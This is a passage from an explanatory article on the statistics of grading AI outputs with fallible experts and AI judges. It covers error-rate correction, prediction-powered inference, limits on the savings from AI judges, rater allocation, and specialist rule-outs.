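Seven grades per output would be slightly worse than five (3.2 points), because sampling error grows faster than grading error shrinks. Mistakes that experts share remove most of the benefit of multiple grades. If every expert misjudges the same 10% of outputs, spread evenly over good and faulty ones, even panels of five would report about 74%.

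### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows how often the graders err can correct the result afterwards, much like a system's score against a noisy reference. When graders may miss faults and fail good outputs at different rates, the formula is

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + sensitivity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example,

(0.71 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.56 / 0.70 = 0.80

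Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The formula removes the nine-point error, but dividing by 0.70 raises the standard error from 1.3 to 1.9 points. According to *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), small errors in the inputs grow in proportion to one over the divisor. For graders who are right only 60% of the time, the divisor is 0.20, so every error is multiplied by five.

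The figure of 1.9 points also holds only if the developer knows the error rates exactly. In practice, the developer has to estimate them by having experts grade gold cases, whose answers are already trusted. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the resulting uncertainty. If the developer uses 400 of the 1,200 grades on gold cases with the same mix of good and faulty outputs, the standard error of the corrected result is 3.4 points, which is no better than with panels of five. However, the correction also works when the experts share mistakes, provided that the gold answers come from another source.

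If a panel of five has to establish each gold answer, a gold case takes six grades. Even the best division of the budget then leaves a standard error of about 5.5 points, so the developer would do better to use the panels' verdicts directly. Gold cases are worthwhile when their answers come from later events or when many projects can share them. If ten projects with the same graders each contributed 400 gold grades, every project could estimate its pass rate to within about 2.4 points.

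Sharing works only while the error rates stay the same, and training a model on the experts' verdicts can change them. Gold cases that are too easy also make the correction less accurate. If the experts judged 90% of gold cases correctly but only 85% of real outputs, the formula would give 76%, which removes just over half of the original error.

However, the gold set does not need to contain the same share of faulty outputs as the real work. Lee and colleagues show that the correction is still right on average as long as the graders' error rates are the same in both sets. *Causal Judge Evaluation* proposes a rival method but finds that the correction handles a change in the mix better. When the mix changed, the rival method's estimates were off by up to 14 points, while the correction's stayed within about one point.

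Lee and colleagues designed their version for AI graders. The AI grades every output, and people grade only enough of them to measure its error rates. By their formula, if the true pass rate is 80%, this gives a better estimate than using the same number of human grades alone only when the AI is right at least 89% of the time on both good and faulty outputs. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers, none of the seven AI judges they tested was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier test, even the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Their comparison treats the human grades as correct, which favours neither method if the experts are reliable but hides a problem if they are not.

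### Letting an AI grade everything

Prediction-powered inference also combines many AI grades with a few human ones, but it doesn't need the AI's two error rates separately. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced it for scientific data. In the example, the AI grades all 10,000 outputs and the experts grade a random 1,200. The estimate is

AI's pass rate on the other 8,800 + (experts' pass rate − AI's pass rate on the 1,200)

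Suppose the AI passes 78% of the 8,800 outputs that no expert saw. Of the 1,200 that both graded, it passes 77% and the experts pass 70%. The AI is seven points more lenient, so the estimated expert pass rate is 78 − 7 = 71%.

The method makes no assumptions about how good the AI is, but it requires the experts' sample to be random, or at least drawn with known probabilities. A developer who sends experts only the AI's low-confidence outputs can't use this simple formula, because the AI's bias on those outputs may differ from its bias on the rest.

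The saving comes from the cases where AI and expert agree, since their difference there is zero. The squared standard error is

(variance of the AI's grades) / 8,800 + (variance of the differences) / 1,200

Suppose the AI agrees with the experts on 90% of outputs, and the disagreements are split evenly between too lenient and too strict. The differences between the AI's and the experts' grades then have a variance of 0.10, compared with 0.21 for the experts' grades, and the standard error falls from 1.3 to 1.0 points. With 77% agreement, the variance of the differences is 0.23 and the standard error rises to 1.5 points, so the developer would have done better to ignore the AI's grades.

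*PPI++* (2023) removes this danger by giving the AI's grades an adjustable weight. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the AI. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is right on average at any fixed weight, so the developer can choose the weight that gives the smallest standard error. With 77% agreement, the best weight is about 0.39.

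| Agreement between AI and experts | Kappa | Standard error at full weight | Standard error at best weight | Equivalent number of expert grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1,200 |
| 77% | 0.44 | 1.5 | 1.2 | about 1,450 |
| 90% | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.9 | about 2,420 |
| 95% | 0.88 | 0.8 | 0.7 | about 3,740 |

Agreement of 77% is only 18 percentage points above the 59% that chance alone would produce. The HealthBench grader agreed with physicians less than 77% of the time, so it might save a developer very little expert time. Developers can work this out before hiring anyone by using the formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which give the number of expert labels a study needs based on how informative the AI's labels are.

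All of these standard errors describe uncertainty around 71%, the pass rate the experts would report, not the true rate of 80%. Prediction-powered inference estimates what the experts would have said if they had graded everything, including their mistakes. If an AI judged every output correctly, it would report 80%, and the method would then subtract nine points to match the experts. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) notes that such methods assume an expert can assign the true label. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) drops that assumption by using several fallible labels per item, but makes other assumptions that the study design can't guarantee.

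Combining methods is simpler. If the developer already knows the experts' error rates, the correction formula turns an estimate of 71% with a standard error of 0.9 points into one of 80% with a standard error of 1.3 points. Without gold cases, the developer can use the AI to supplement a panel instead. Panels of five on 240 outputs had a typical total error of 3.1 points, mostly because 240 is a small sample. An AI that agreed with the panels on 90% of outputs, again with balanced disagreements, would reduce the total error to about 2.5 points.

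### The twofold limit

In the example, 90% agreement roughly doubles the value of the experts' grades. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this value can at most double when the model under test is at least as good as its AI judge.

Their result concerns pass-or-fail scores and a random sample of expert grades. However many grades the AI supplies, no method that is right on average can make the experts' grades worth more than

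1 / (1 − correlation²)

times their number, where the correlation is between the AI's grades and the experts'. If the AI agrees with the experts no more often than the tested model passes, the squared correlation is at most one half, and the factor is at most two.

A judge that usually agrees with experts helps little when nearly every output passes. If a model passes 95% of the time, and the judge agrees with experts 95% of the time and disagrees equally often in each direction, each expert grade is worth only 1.3 grades without the judge. In the running example, where experts pass 71% of outputs, the same agreement made each grade worth about three. The limit doesn't apply to that example because the judge agrees with the experts far more often than the model passes.

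Dorner and colleagues also measured the possible savings on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on a set of expert comparisons between chatbots. When the judge gave right-or-wrong verdicts, the savings factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped a little, but the factor still didn't exceed the limit for models as good as the judge. The models are old now, but the limit is a theorem and doesn't depend on them.

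The limit of two depends on judging being about as hard as the task. The factor can exceed two if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the tested model, for example because checking is much easier than solving. If the judge makes half as many mistakes, the limit rises to four. A developer can also sample some kinds of output more heavily than others, though Dorner and colleagues found that this rarely raised the factor above the limit for the best models. To make 1,200 expert grades as informative as 12,000 in the running example, the AI would have to agree with the experts on about 98% of outputs.

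Skipping the expert sample altogether is riskier than these modest savings might suggest. An AI judge that agrees with experts on 90% of cases can put one model's pass rate ten points too high and another's ten points too low. Dorner and colleagues took Claude Sonnet's answers to MMLU and created fictional better models by correcting some of its mistakes. GPT-4, which was right on 84% of the questions, then scored the models against its own answers and ranked them badly out of order, because a better model loses points whenever it correctly answers a question that GPT-4 gets wrong.

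### More outputs or more graders per output

In the first table, several grades per output worked better for estimating a pass rate. Choosing the better of two models is a different problem, because graders who err equally often on both shrink the measured gap between the models but don't reverse it.

Suppose one model's true pass rate is 80% and the other's is 76%, and the developer collects 600 grades for each. With one grade per output, the expected gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.8, and the better model scores higher about 85% of the time. With three grades on each of 200 outputs, the expected gap is 3.5 points, but the smaller sample adds so much noise that the better model scores higher only 79% of the time.

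Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, proved a similar result for comparing two programs that answer yes-or-no questions. With a large enough budget, labeling many items once each identifies the better program more reliably than taking majority votes on fewer items. A numerical search over more than four billion settings found no exception for smaller budgets. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same with real ratings, as rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

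The result can fail if the graders' mistakes favour the worse model. This is a risk with AI outputs because training can make wrong answers more convincing. The result also fails if obtaining another item takes a lot of time or money compared with grading it, which is rarely true of a chatbot's answers but may be of a week-long research task.

Other researchers recommend many more graders per item because they study judgements, such as how offensive a comment is, where they treat the spread of opinions as the truth. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found that five to ten responses per item were too few for many common measures, and that as many as 100 could be worthwhile for a fixed budget. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) extended this work to judgements that sort items into categories.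 They simulated models and raters based on real collections of ratings, and found that about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough to tell two models apart, usually with more than ten raters per item.

In Google's account of that work, *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) explain that the choice between more items and more raters depends on the measure. If a developer only wants to know whether a model matches the majority, more items help more than more raters. To learn whether raters split 90 to 10 or 55 to 45, the developer needs more raters per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) adds that raters have lasting habits, so a study needs more of them than it would if every rating were independent. For one collection of comments rated for toxicity, accounting for these habits raised the best number of raters per item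 from 9 to 20.

Most of these ratings came from crowds of ordinary people. At 12 grades per output, 1,200 expert grades would cover only 100 outputs, and in a narrow field there may not be 12 experts to ask. The approach makes sense for a few important disputes over values, such as the psychiatrists' disagreement over whether a chatbot must remind users that it is an AI.

For training labels, the best mix of quality and quantity depends on the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) assumed that a good label costs $1 and a poor one 10 cents, and compared models trained on different mixtures. Buying only poor labels worked best for budgets up to $64, a mixture worked best for budgets of a few hundred dollars, and buying only good labels worked best above $1,024.

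### Specialists who can only rule answers out

So far we have assumed that every expert can judge every output. For some questions no single expert can, because the answer might lie in any of several specialties. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be sure that it isn't the heart.

In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use such partial knowledge to score an AI. Each question has several possible answers, each belonging to one specialist's field. For every question, the developer picks one specialist at random and asks whether the correct answer lies in that person's field. A yes identifies the correct answer, while a no rules out one option.

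If the AI chose the option that the specialist ruled out, it was wrong. If it chose another option, it may still be wrong. With four options, a random rule-out exposes a wrong answer one time in three, so the developer can work back from the share of AI answers that survive. For K options,

accuracy = (K − 1) × share surviving − (K − 2)

An AI that is right on 80% of questions is wrong on 20%, and rule-outs identify a third of those errors, or 6.7% of all its answers. The other 93.3% are not ruled out, and 3 × 0.933 − 2 recovers the AI's accuracy of 80%.

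Rule-outs carry less information than full answers. Yin and colleagues' formula puts the number of rule-outs needed to match the precision of one full answer at 1 + (K − 2) / accuracy, where K is the number of options and accuracy is the AI's. With four options and 80% accuracy, that number is 3.5, so 1,200 rule-outs are worth about 343 full answers. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, it rises to 71. The method works best when there are few options and the AI is usually right.

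In practice the developer also gets some full answers. With four options, putting 1,200 questions to randomly chosen specialists would produce about 300 yeses, which are full answers, and 900 noes, which each rule out one option. Combining them gives a standard error of 1.7 points, compared with 1.2 if someone could answer all 1,200 questions fully. These figures assume that specialists never err. If they wrongly said no to one in ten of the cases that belong to their field, the estimate from the noes alone would fall from 80% to about 73%.

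Yin and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers. When the task was to sort summaries of medical papers by type of disease, full answers alone gave 70.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 1.0 points. With rule-outs added, accuracy was 69.7% and the standard deviation was about 0.7 points. They also used rule-outs to guide an automatic search for ways to organise AI agents, and the resulting systems did better than ones people had designed.

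No specialists took part in the tests. The researchers generated the rule-outs from the known answers, so the tests confirm the arithmetic but don't show how reliably a cardiologist can rule out a heart problem. The method also needs a fixed list of options, each belonging to exactly one specialty. Yin and colleagues suggest using it for software debugging, where each team of engineers would say whether a bug comes from its component. The method would be much harder to apply to a long report with one hidden flaw.

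### Finding faults instead of counting them

A pass rate helps a developer decide whether to release a model. Someone who has to remove faulty outputs before customers see them needs to use the 1,200 grades differently.

In the example, 2,000 of the 10,000 outputs are faulty. Experts who grade a random 1,200 will see about 240 faulty outputs and catch 204. Suppose instead that an AI grades everything first, is also right 85% of the time, and makes its mistakes independently of the experts. It will flag 2,900 outputs, of which 1,700 are faulty. If the experts grade 1,200 of the flagged outputs, they will see about 703 faulty ones and catch nearly 600, about three times as many as with random grading.

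The AI has also passed 300 faulty outputs that no expert will look at. A random check of 200 of the outputs it passed would contain about eight faulty ones. The experts would flag 36 of the 200 as faulty, but 29 of those would be good. A second expert could regrade the 36 in little time and would clear most of the false alarms. So small panels are useful even in a system that relies mainly on AI sorting, as long as they judge only the few outputs where a second opinion is likely to change the result.

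### Choosing between the responses

The table compares the three responses, with costs from the running example.

| Response | Fault it corrects | Fault it leaves | Cost | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjudication panel | Slips, and details that one member noticed and others can confirm | Mistakes that all members share, and disputes over values | About 2.3 grades per output with arbitration, or three to five with a majority vote | Each verdict matters, and the experts' mistakes are mostly independent |
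| Gold standard | A pass rate that is too high or too low because graders err, even if they all err alike | Wrong verdicts on individual outputs, and any kind of fault missing from the gold cases | One grade per gold case if the answer is already known, or six if a panel of five must establish it | Later events or proofs supply the answers, or many projects can share the cases |
| AI-assisted grading | Sampling error, and faults in outputs that experts have no time to read | The experts' own mistakes, and faults that both the AI and the experts miss | A new random sample of expert grades for every model, with savings of at most half when the model is as good as its judge | The AI agrees closely with the experts, or the aim is to find faulty outputs among thousands |
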